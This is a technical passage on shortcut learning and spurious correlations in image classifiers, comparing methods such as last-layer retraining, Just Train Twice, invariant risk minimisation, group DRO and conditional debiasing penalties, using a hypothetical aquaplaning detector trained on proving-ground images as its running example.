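A network may already have learned to detect the water but give the place too much influence on its answer. In that case, a developer can keep most of the network and replace only its last layer, which combines the features into a score for each class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, call this deep feature reweighting, or DFR. It has three steps:

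1. Train the whole network in the usual way on all the images, including the biased ones.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from each cell, and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The new layer is a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Because there can be many more features than images in the balanced set, Kirichenko and colleagues use a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They also fit the layer on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

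One study examined whether a network still learns about birds from biased training images. It trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds and tested them on images with and without backgrounds.

| Background matches the bird in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no link) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
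| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained with no birds on the "wrong" background classified birds well once the background was removed. This is encouraging for Continental, but the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many pictures of birds and probably very few of aquaplaning.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without this advantage, using pairs of small pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit in the upper picture always matched the label in training, the networks again ignored the lower picture. With a retrained last layer, the networks could still classify the lower picture accurately when it showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. So when no training image contradicts the shortcut, a network may not learn the features for a difficult signal, in which case retraining the last layer is not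 enough.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the usual version of Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. It needs location labels only for the small balanced set. But that set must include every combination of label and location, so Continental would still need aquaplaning images from public roads.

Results on medical images are less favourable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR could improve results on the worst group, but that the network remained susceptible to misleading cues. Bender and colleagues add that a few images from a rare group do not cover all its variety, and that groups shrink quickly when there are several misleading cues. If time of day and type of camera also predict aquaplaning, and each has two values, four groups become 16.

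### When nobody recorded the location

If the location is unknown, the mistakes of a biased classifier may help identify the rare images. The best-known method of this kind is Just Train Twice (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*:

1. Train a network for a limited time.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network in which each of these images counts λ times.

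Suppose the first network classifies the 1,000 images above by location alone. It gets 90 wrong: the 10 aquaplaning images from public roads and the 80 safe ones from the proving ground. The developer can count each of these 90 images about 13 times without knowing where any image was taken. Aquaplaning then makes up 15% of the weighted images in both locations, so location no longer predicts the label.

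On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of all its mistakes. JTT still raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on that dataset, and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

An older method, Learning from Failure, trains both networks at the same time. One uses a loss that favours easy images, so it tends to learn the shortcut. The other gives each image the weight

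biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + own loss),

which is high if the shortcut fails on that image. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, this method reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA.

Both methods need the biased network to make mistakes on the training images. If all aquaplaning images came from the proving ground and all safe ones from public roads, a network that recognised only the place would make no mistakes, so there would be nothing to reweight. With Continental's data, that network would misclassify only the safe images from the proving ground. Giving those images more weight might reduce false alarms there, but every public-road image in the training data would still be labelled safe.

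A network can also make no mistakes because it has memorised the exceptions. Liu and colleagues therefore stop training the first network early. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes through the training data worked well, but much shorter or longer training did not. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) warns that JTT can fail if its first network overfits, and that related methods fail if they infer the groups wrongly. For a road camera, the first network's mistakes might mostly be blurred or mislabelled images, which JTT would then emphasise.

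### Several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses training data from several environments, such as different sites or seasons. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe its aim as learning only features that are stable across these environments. To do this, the network has to learn a representation R for which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. If missing lane markings indicate aquaplaning in 95% of cases at one site but 70% at another, the best classifier would give them different weights at the two sites, so R should leave them out.

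The main theoretical objection is that a few environments cannot expose every shortcut. Suppose two location features, the lack of markings and the grain of the asphalt, are linked to the label. The table gives their average values in aquaplaning images. Safe images have the same averages with the opposite sign, and the random variation is the same everywhere.

| Environment | Lack of markings | Asphalt grain | Sum |
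|---|---|---|---|
| First site | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second site | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| In use | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither feature is stable, but their sum predicts the label equally well at both sites, so IRM does not reject it, even though the sum is useless on public roads. In a linear model like this one, ruling out every such combination generally requires more environments than location features. A photograph of a road contains many location features, and there are few proving grounds to serve as environments.

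Continental can't simply treat the proving ground and public roads as two environments, either. All its public-road images belong to the safe class, so they don't show how any feature differs between the classes there.

In practice, IRM has often done little better than ordinary training. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) compares several methods on test data that differ increasingly from the training data. At the largest shift, IRM scored 66.7%, ordinary training 67.1% and a DRO method 69.9%.

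### Simple balancing against elaborate methods

Comparisons between papers can mislead because ordinary training gives very different results on the same dataset. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% with standard settings, while Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5% after trying 50 combinations of settings. That difference is larger than most of the gains papers report for new methods.

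Idrissi and colleagues tuned all their methods in the same way. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with an average that includes two text datasets.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% |
| JTT | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| Weights that balance the classes | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% |
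| Weights that balance the cells | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% |
| Discarding images to balance the cells | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best average only because of one text dataset, MultiNLI, on which it scored 78.0% and discarding examples scored 68.9%. On the other three datasets, discarding did slightly better on average (82.2% against 81.3%), and each pass through the data took 5 minutes, compared with 39 for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading cue in MultiNLI affects only a small part of the data, so balancing discards too many useful examples to remove it. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) still describes balancing as a simple and effective baseline, though it cites evidence that exactly equal groups are not always best.

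Retraining the last layer did better in a broader comparison. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. Without group labels in either the training or the validation data, average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for ordinary training, 60.1% for JTT and 66.2% for DFR. Another method, which retrains the classifier after balancing the classes, scored 66.1%. DFR scored especially high on Waterbirds, at 89.0%, probably because it fits the last layer on validation images, which are less biased than the training images.

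Yang and colleagues also examined datasets where a classifier must handle attributes missing from the training data, which is the closest case to an empty cell. Balancing the last layer lowered worst-group accuracy on these datasets by 0.4 points on average, but raised it by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a misleading correlation.

Higher worst-group accuracy can also mean more false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision in the class where precision was worst. Suppose an aquaplaning detector is right for 90% of the images in every group, but only 1% of the images in use show aquaplaning. For every 1,000 images, it gives 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are right.

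Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark could do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the developer's own problem. This is sensible, but none of the standard benchmarks closely resembles images of tarmac seen through water.

The rare images can also look different in use from those in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that a method called PDE had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original CelebA than the paper's own method. When the researchers changed the images within the smallest group, PDE's score dropped by about 34.7%. For Continental, a few images from one flooded street might not represent motorways at night.

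Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison used conditions closer to Continental's, with few images, a very strong misleading link, and the same link in the validation data. They tested group DRO and DFR against methods that use explanations of a classifier's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds edited images to the training data. Bender helped develop that method, so an independent test would be useful. They also applied group DRO only to networks that were already biased, although developers usually use it from the start of training.

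### Choosing the settings

Every method in this section has settings, such as the strength of regularisation or the number of training steps. Developers choose these settings by comparing results on a validation set, which contains images separate from the training and test sets. If the validation set has the same bias as the training set, they may choose settings that favour the shortcut.

Suppose the validation set has the same proportions as the 1,000 images above. Each rule in the table decides when to warn the driver.

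| Rule | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst class | Accuracy in the worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn about any heavy spray | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% |
| Warn at the proving ground | 91.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Warn about heavy spray at the proving ground | 96.3% | 85.5% | 0% |

A developer who chooses by overall accuracy will pick the last rule, which never warns on public roads. Only the accuracy in the worst cell clearly identifies the best rule, and calculating it requires location labels and images in every cell.

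When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, and Learning from Failure's fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by at least 10 points on average for every method, including ordinary training. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

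Methods that need no group labels for training may still depend on them for validation, which is easy to overlook. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT and DFR among the methods that rely on group labels in the validation data. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method, even those designed to work without group labels.

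Yang and colleagues found a partial workaround, which is to choose the model with the best accuracy in its worst class. On average, this lost only 1.8 points of worst-group accuracy compared with the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0 points. In the table above, the worst-class criterion rules out the last rule because ten of the aquaplaning images come from public roads. But if all 200 came from the proving ground, that rule would also score 90% in its worst class, and the criterion could no longer distinguish it from the rule that uses only the spray.

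A small validation set may be enough for choosing settings, but a handful of images is not. JTT kept its accuracy on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth of its size, about 120 images, but its accuracy fell to 76.0% when they halved that. Delzer and Bender found that their validation sets had too few rare images to choose settings reliably. If Continental's validation set held only two images of aquaplaning on a public road, accuracy on them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

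Continental would therefore need separate sets of such images for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. Using the same image in more than one set would make the test too optimistic or the choice of settings less reliable. If Continental had 30 such images and divided them equally, it would have ten for the test. Even if the classifier detected all ten, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%.

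## Can a training penalty make the classifier ignore a known location?

Continental knows where it took each image, so it could penalise its classifier during training for relying on location. The usual penalty would also penalise a perfect aquaplaning detector. Reimers and colleagues proposed one that does not, and it gave slightly better results on their images of cats and dogs. But such a penalty would have to compare images of the same class from different places, and it could not do this for aquaplaning because all of Continental's aquaplaning images come from the Contidrom.

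### A second loss

Adversarial debiasing divides a network at some layer into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a representation R, and a predictor, which turns R into an answer. (R can also be the answer itself.) Training then minimises

classification loss + β · debiasing loss.

The classification loss measures how wrong the answers are, the debiasing loss measures how much R reveals about the location B, and β sets the balance between them.

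In the basic version, the debiasing loss comes from a second network, the adversary:

1. The feature extractor computes R for a batch of images.
2. The adversary predicts each image's location from R, and gradient descent improves these predictions.
3. Gradient descent changes the feature extractor so that the predictor's answers get better and the adversary's get worse.
4. The program repeats these steps with the next batch.

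The penalty is meant to make the representation R independent of the location B (R ⊥ B) while R still depends on the label L. If it succeeds, the adversary can only guess the location. The program needs location labels during training but not when the camera is used on the road.

Even a detector that ignores the location warns more often at the proving ground. In the first example, a perfect detector warns for 300 of the 400 proving-ground images and none of the 600 from public roads. An adversary given only these outputs could correctly attribute every warning to the proving ground, so the penalty would be high.

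To bring the penalty to zero, the detector would have to warn equally often in both places. If it warned for a share r of the images from each place, it could catch at most 400r cases of aquaplaning but would give 600r false alarms. The most accurate detector with zero penalty therefore never warns.

Reimers and colleagues cite a milder case from earlier research. Debiasing made an age classifier depend less on gender, but its accuracy on an unbiased test set fell from 78.9% to 78.1%.

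### Independence within each class

Reimers and colleagues propose a different target, R ⊥ B | L. Like their earlier test for whether a trained classifier uses a feature, it compares only images with the same label. A perfect detector meets this target because it warns for every aquaplaning image and no safe image, wherever the images come from.

They prove the difference between the two targets for a linear model, in which every variable is a number:

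- B = α₁S + α₂B*, where S is the signal (the water) and B* is the part of the location that has nothing to do with the water
- L = ζ₁S

A perfect classifier F recovers S from the image and outputs ζ₁S. The proof measures dependence by covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to rise together. Since S and B* are independent,

Cov(F, B) = ζ₁α₁ Var(S).

This is zero only if the water never varies, the dataset is unbiased (α₁ = 0) or the label doesn't depend on the water (ζ₁ = 0). To hold the label constant, the proof uses the partial covariance, which subtracts whatever the label explains:

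Cov(F, B | L) = Cov(F, B) − Cov(F, L) · Cov(B, L) / Var(L).

Suppose α₁ = 0.8, α₂ = 0.6 and ζ₁ = 1, and S and B* both have variance 1. The ordinary covariance is then 0.8, and the partial covariance is 0.8 − 1 × 0.8 / 1 = 0.

With the same numbers, if a strong penalty forces the ordinary covariance to zero, the best remaining linear classifier is S − 0.8B. Its correlation with the label is only 0.6 in training, compared with 1 for the perfect classifier, and about 0.78 when location and water are independent, as on public roads. It also uses the location it was supposed to ignore, by lowering the score of images from the proving ground.

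### What the theorem leaves open

The result for the conditional target can be proved without linear equations. A perfect classifier's answer equals the label, so once we know the label, the answer is constant and therefore independent of any variable B. This holds for any kind of image, so the conditional penalty leaves the right solution available, which is an advantage over the usual penalty.

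A classifier can meet the target and still use the location. If each class comes from only one location, a classifier that recognises only the place has a penalty of zero, for the same reason that the earlier test has no power in that case. In the linear model, a classifier that outputs B has a partial covariance with B of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because B varies for reasons unrelated to the label. If B depended only on the water (α₂ = 0), the partial covariance would be zero and the penalty would have no effect.

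Continental's data are slightly better than that, because the safe images come from both kinds of place. The earlier classifier that adds points for the place scores safe images differently in the two kinds of place, so the conditional penalty is positive. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking those points.

This also helps with aquaplaning only if the place affects the score in the same way in both classes. In a neural network, the effect can differ between classes. For example, the classifier in the last column below counts heavy spray only if the image shows the Contidrom.

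| Image | Spray | Spray plus place (warns above 3) | Heavy spray counts only at the Contidrom (warns above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, Contidrom | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Wet, public road | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aquaplaning, Contidrom | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Aquaplaning, public road (not in training) | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Both classifiers get every training image right and miss aquaplaning on public roads. But the second one has a penalty of zero, because it gives safe images the same score in both places.

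Safe images with unusually heavy spray, taken both at the Contidrom and on public roads, would reveal a classifier that still uses location, because it would score them 3 at the Contidrom and 0 on a public road. These are probably the most useful images Continental could add for this method without requiring drivers to aquaplane in traffic.

The linear proof also treats the label as an exact multiple of the signal, but "safe" covers roads ranging from dry to nearly flooded. If the safe Contidrom images are wetter than the other safe images, the penalty would push the network to discard information about water. Applying the penalty only to the final yes-or-no answer would avoid this for a perfect detector, but a yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient for training, so developers have to apply the penalty to scores or probabilities.

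### Three ways to measure the dependence

Gradient descent can't use the yes-or-no result of a statistical independence test as a penalty, because the penalty must change smoothly with the weights. Reimers and colleagues tried three measures of dependence that do, estimating each from one batch of images at a time.

**Conditional mutual information** measures how much R reveals about B once L is known:

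Σ p(r, b, l) · ln [ p(l) p(r, b, l) / ( p(r, l) p(b, l) ) ].

Suppose the safe images are split evenly between the proving ground and public roads, and the classifier gives a high score to 80% of those from the proving ground and 20% of those from public roads. The mutual information within the safe class is then about 0.19. It would be 0 if the two shares were equal. Because R consists of continuous numbers, the program has to estimate the probabilities by placing a small bell curve around each image in the batch.

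**Conditional kernel dependence** compares pairs of images. One table records how similar each pair is in R, and another how similar it is in B. If pairs from similar places also tend to have similar representations, R depends on the place. The loss is

tr(G_R S_L G_B S_L),

where G_R and G_B are the two tables after centring, tr adds up the diagonal of their product, and S_L reduces the similarity that the label explains. It only reduces it, though. With two equally common classes, at least four ninths of the label's contribution remains in the formula as printed, so even a perfect classifier would not bring this loss exactly to zero.

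**Partial maximum correlation** is the closest to the original adversary. Two small networks, f and g, look for the transformations of R and B that are most strongly correlated after the label's contribution has gone:

max over f and g of PC(f(R), g(B) | L),

where PC is the partial correlation. The classifier then trains to make this maximum small. An earlier method by Adeli and colleagues transformed only R and used the ordinary correlation. That can be zero even if R and B are dependent.

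All three losses can handle several bias variables at once, such as place and time of day, but they require a numerical value of each variable for every image. Reimers and colleagues warn that conditional dependence is harder to estimate stably than ordinary dependence, especially from small batches.

### Crosses and squares

For their first test, Reimers and colleagues generated 8 × 8 pixel images of a cross or a square. Every cross was green and every square was violet in the training images, but shape and colour were independent in the test images. One task was to classify the images by shape, with colour as the bias variable, and the other was to classify them by colour, with shape as the bias variable.

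They compared their losses with four earlier methods, one by Adeli and colleagues, two by Zhang and colleagues, and one by Kim and colleagues. The figures are averages over 100 networks with different random starting weights.

| Method | Name the shape | Name the colour |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Adeli | 74.7% | 77.6% |
| Zhang, adversary sees R | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| Zhang, adversary sees R and the label | 74.7% | 75.0% |
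| Kim | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Conditional mutual information | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Conditional kernel dependence | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Partial maximum correlation | 85.4% | 86.7% |

On the shape task, all four earlier methods did worse than ordinary training. The new losses clearly beat those methods, but their lead over ordinary training is less certain. The standard errors are 1.3 to 2.1 points, so the gains of 2.1 to 3.5 points are only about 1 to 1.7 times the standard error of the difference. The gains of about 8 points on the colour task are much more convincing.

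These standard errors also mean that individual networks varied a great deal. For ordinary training, a standard error of 1.6 points over 100 runs implies a standard deviation of about 16 points. A developer who trains only one or a few detectors might therefore get one much better or worse than the average.

Although every training cross in this dataset is green, a conditional penalty has something to act on because the colours vary slightly. The preprint *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) uses hues of 0.3 and 0.9, adds random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to every pixel, and takes the average colour of the noisy image as B. If the noise differs independently from pixel to pixel, the average hue within a class typically varies by only about 0.007, while the classes are 0.6 apart.

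The place name doesn't vary across the aquaplaning images, because all of them come from the Contidrom. Continental could instead use a measurement that varies a little even at one site, such as the average brightness of the tarmac beside the water. The penalty would then discourage the detector from reacting to small differences in brightness. The engineers would still have to assume that the detector also doesn't react to the much larger difference between the Contidrom and a motorway.

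In the preprint, Reimers and colleagues also used three statistical tests to check whether each finished classifier met the conditional target on the unbiased test images. On the shape task, none of the networks trained with the new losses passed any of the tests. On the colour task, almost all of them passed, but so did almost all the networks trained without debiasing, whose accuracy was 8 points lower. The penalties evidently improved accuracy, but these results make it harder to say that they did so by making the networks ignore B.

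### Does the condition on the label make the difference?

To find out, Reimers and colleagues removed the condition from each of their losses and trained the networks again.

| Measure of dependence | Task | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Shape | 58.3% | 84.0% |
| Mutual information | Colour | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Kernel dependence | Shape | 74.4% | 84.6% |
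| Kernel dependence | Colour | 59.0% | 86.8% |
| Maximum correlation | Shape | 75.7% | 85.4% |
| Maximum correlation | Colour | 80.7% | 86.7% |

The conditional version scored higher in all six comparisons. In two of them, kernel dependence and maximum correlation on the shape task, the settings also differed. For example, the unconditional correlation loss had 16 times the weight and trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of 30. In the other four, the settings were identical and the conditional version still scored 3.8 to 27.8 points higher. This is strong evidence that the conditional target is better on these images.

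The comparison with earlier methods is less fair. Reimers and colleagues searched for good settings for their own losses, but for the earlier methods they used the penalty values from the original papers. They note that an unrestricted search could have turned those penalties off and matched ordinary training.

One of the earlier methods, a version by Zhang and colleagues, already gave the adversary both R and the label. R could then help the adversary only by adding information that the label didn't contain, which is close to the conditional target. This method still did no better than the other earlier ones, so the form of the loss and its settings seem to matter as well as the target.

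### Cats and dogs

The gains were much smaller on real photographs. Reimers and colleagues used the eleven training sets described earlier and tested only the new form of the kernel loss, because it was the least sensitive to settings. These are seven of the eleven results, each averaged over three runs.

| Dark-furred dogs and light-furred cats in training | No debiasing | Kernel loss without the condition | Kernel loss with the condition |
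|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% |
| 50% (no link) | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

With a partial link, the conditional loss beat ordinary training in seven of eight training sets, and its average gain over all eight was 0.85 points. The largest gain, at 90%, was 1.8 points, about a fifth of the accuracy lost because of the link. At 10%, the penalty recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. The unconditional loss did worse than no penalty in seven of the eight sets.

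When the link was complete, the conditional loss lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in one direction and raised it by 0.4 in the other. We would expect this, because the only fur labels are "dark" and "light", and every animal of a species has the same one when the link is complete. The same applies to the aquaplaning images if their only location label is "Contidrom".

Reimers and colleagues emphasise that the result without debiasing lay outside their method's 95% confidence interval in six of the sets. But those intervals are uncertain because each result comes from three runs.

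Continental would also have difficulty choosing the settings. In the experiments with crosses and squares, Reimers and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of settings and evaluated them on an unbiased validation set. Continental has no unbiased images of aquaplaning, and choosing β by accuracy on biased images would tend to favour a value close to zero.

### Choosing the target from the causes

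Other researchers reached the conditional target by a different route, and their work also shows when the unconditional one is right. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, begin with what a developer really wants: the classifier should give the same answer if the same car and the same water had been on another road. They call this counterfactual invariance. Since nobody can photograph one event in two places, they work out which independence would have to hold in ordinary data:

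- If the thing that the label describes causes what is in the input, the prediction must be independent of B given L.
- If the input causes the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to B, the prediction must be independent of B without any condition.

Predicting how many people will mark a product review as helpful is an example of the second case, because readers vote after reading the text. Aquaplaning is an example of the first case, because the water and the floating tyre cause the spray in the picture.

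Veitch and colleagues trained language models on product reviews, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about images. In one, they altered the words "the" and "a" so that they carried a misleading signal. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty and, at best, 2.8% with the unconditional penalty. On unaltered reviews from the first case, the unconditional penalty made the models more sensitive to changes in irrelevant words, but on reviews from the second case it gave the best results on shifted data. A developer therefore needs to consider how the data arose when choosing a penalty.

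This independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but doesn't guarantee it. The paper's proof that a counterfactually invariant classifier is the best choice for the worst possible shift requires every location to appear with more than one label. Public roads in Continental's data do not meet this condition.

### Reweighting first

Makar, Packer and colleagues consider the same kind of image problem as Reimers and colleagues in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021), but recommend the unconditional target. The two recommendations are compatible because Makar and colleagues first use the formula from the previous section to weight the images so that location and label become independent. In the linear proof, this amounts to setting α₁ to 0, which makes the covariance between a perfect classifier and the location zero.

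In the earlier set of 1,000 images, ten of which show aquaplaning on public roads, a perfect detector warns for 70% of the proving-ground images and 1.4% of the public-road images before weighting. After weighting, both rates are 20%, so the detector no longer incurs the unconditional penalty.

Makar and colleagues measure dependence by the maximum mean discrepancy. Each function in a chosen family has one average value over the representations from the first place and another over those from the second, and the discrepancy is the largest difference between these averages for any function in the family. They tested the penalty on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the possible shortcut. In training, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. The table shows the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with pneumonia above one without it, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

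| Training | Sex unrelated to pneumonia in the test | Same link as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Unconditional penalty only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty only | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and unconditional penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The combination did best when the link disappeared. The conditional penalty is also valid in theory, but Makar and colleagues suspect that it did worse because dividing each batch by label leaves few images for each comparison. In the set of 1,000 images, about half of all batches of 64 would contain no aquaplaning image from a public road. With only five repetitions, though, the difference between 0.71 and 0.75 is not conclusive, and the weighted method had an advantage that the conditional one lacked.

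The paper's method for choosing settings may be its most useful part for a developer without unbiased validation images. Makar and colleagues first reject every model whose representations differ significantly between the two groups in weighted validation data, then choose the best-performing model from the rest. This would solve Continental's problem with β, but only if the engineers had a reasonable number of images in every cell.

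### When place and signal mix

Even perfect weights may not be enough if one visible property depends on both the place and the signal. Dark tarmac, for example, can mean wet asphalt or dark asphalt. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two measurements, roughly the label minus the bias variable and the label plus the bias variable. A classifier that adds them cancels out the bias variable. But if one measurement is noisier, the most accurate classifier on the weighted data gives them unequal weights, so its output still depends partly on the bias variable and it can fail when the link between bias and label changes.

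The paper's method, NuRD, therefore weights the data and also requires R and L together to be independent of B. The weights already make L independent of B, so the only additional requirement is R ⊥ B | L, which is the conditional target again. Weighting does not change this condition, because all images in a cell get the same weight and R varies within the cell as it did before.

The target of Makar and colleagues is slightly weaker, because the location's effects in the two classes can cancel. Suppose a detector catches all aquaplaning at the proving ground and gives no false alarms there, but on public roads it catches only 80% and gives false alarms for 5% of safe images. If 20% of the weighted images in each place show aquaplaning, the detector warns for 20% of them in both places. The unconditional penalty on its answers is then zero, though the classification loss still counts the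 mistakes.

NuRD can also work without a label for the location. On a version of Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues used the outer border of each picture as B. The background matched the bird in 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Accuracy was 66% with ordinary training and 83% with NuRD, while a model trained on balanced data reached 90%. On chest X-rays from two collections, they used the border outside the lungs as B, and accuracy rose from 37% to 61%. Guessing would give 50%. They chose all the models without unbiased validation data.

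An image's border is a suitable B only if it contains no information about the signal except through the bias. The edge of a road image may still show wet tarmac, in which case the method would suppress some of the evidence for water. NuRD also assumes that every combination of label and background can occur in training, so it also cannot compensate for Continental's empty cell, the combination with no training examples.

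### Newer penalties

Recent methods are often simpler, but they depend on the same comparisons. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, average the representations for each class and place and penalise the squared distance between the averages within a class:

(1/C) Σ ‖μ(class, place 1) − μ(class, place 2)‖² / d,

where C is the number of classes and d is the number of values in the representation. On UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 82.7%. On Waterbirds the gain was smaller, from 79.0% to 83.2%. Group DRO, which also uses group labels in training, reached 88.8% there without the penalty and 89.9% with it.

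If a class has never appeared in one of the places, the program leaves it out of the penalty. For Continental, the penalty would therefore align the safe images but not the aquaplaning images.

Deng and colleagues also tested what remained in the representation. They took networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA and replaced the last layer with a new one trained on the biased data. For networks trained with group DRO alone, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%. For those trained with group DRO and the penalty, the new layer reached 64.1%. This difference matters to developers who reuse a network for later versions of a detector. But a simple classifier could still identify the person's sex from the representation 72.2% of the time, down from 92.5%, which is possible because two groups can have the same average and still differ in other ways.

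*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) starts from the same causal model as Makar and colleagues but does not change how the classifier is trained. Instead, a language model rewrites the shortcut in each text when the classifier is in use, for example by changing the names and pronouns in a biography. The equivalent for a road camera would be to change the tarmac in each image without changing the water, which is as difficult in use as in training.

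A penalty can also miss a shortcut based on the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes skin-lesion classifiers that learned to associate coloured patches with benign lesions. Penalising attention to the patches reduced the bias, but the classifiers still treated their absence as a sign of cancer and failed on malignant lesions when the researchers inserted patches. Penalising both presence and absence gave the highest average accuracy. If the Contidrom has no lane markings, a classifier could treat their absence as a sign of aquaplaning, and a penalty on the pixels that show markings would have no pixels to penalise in the aquaplaning images.
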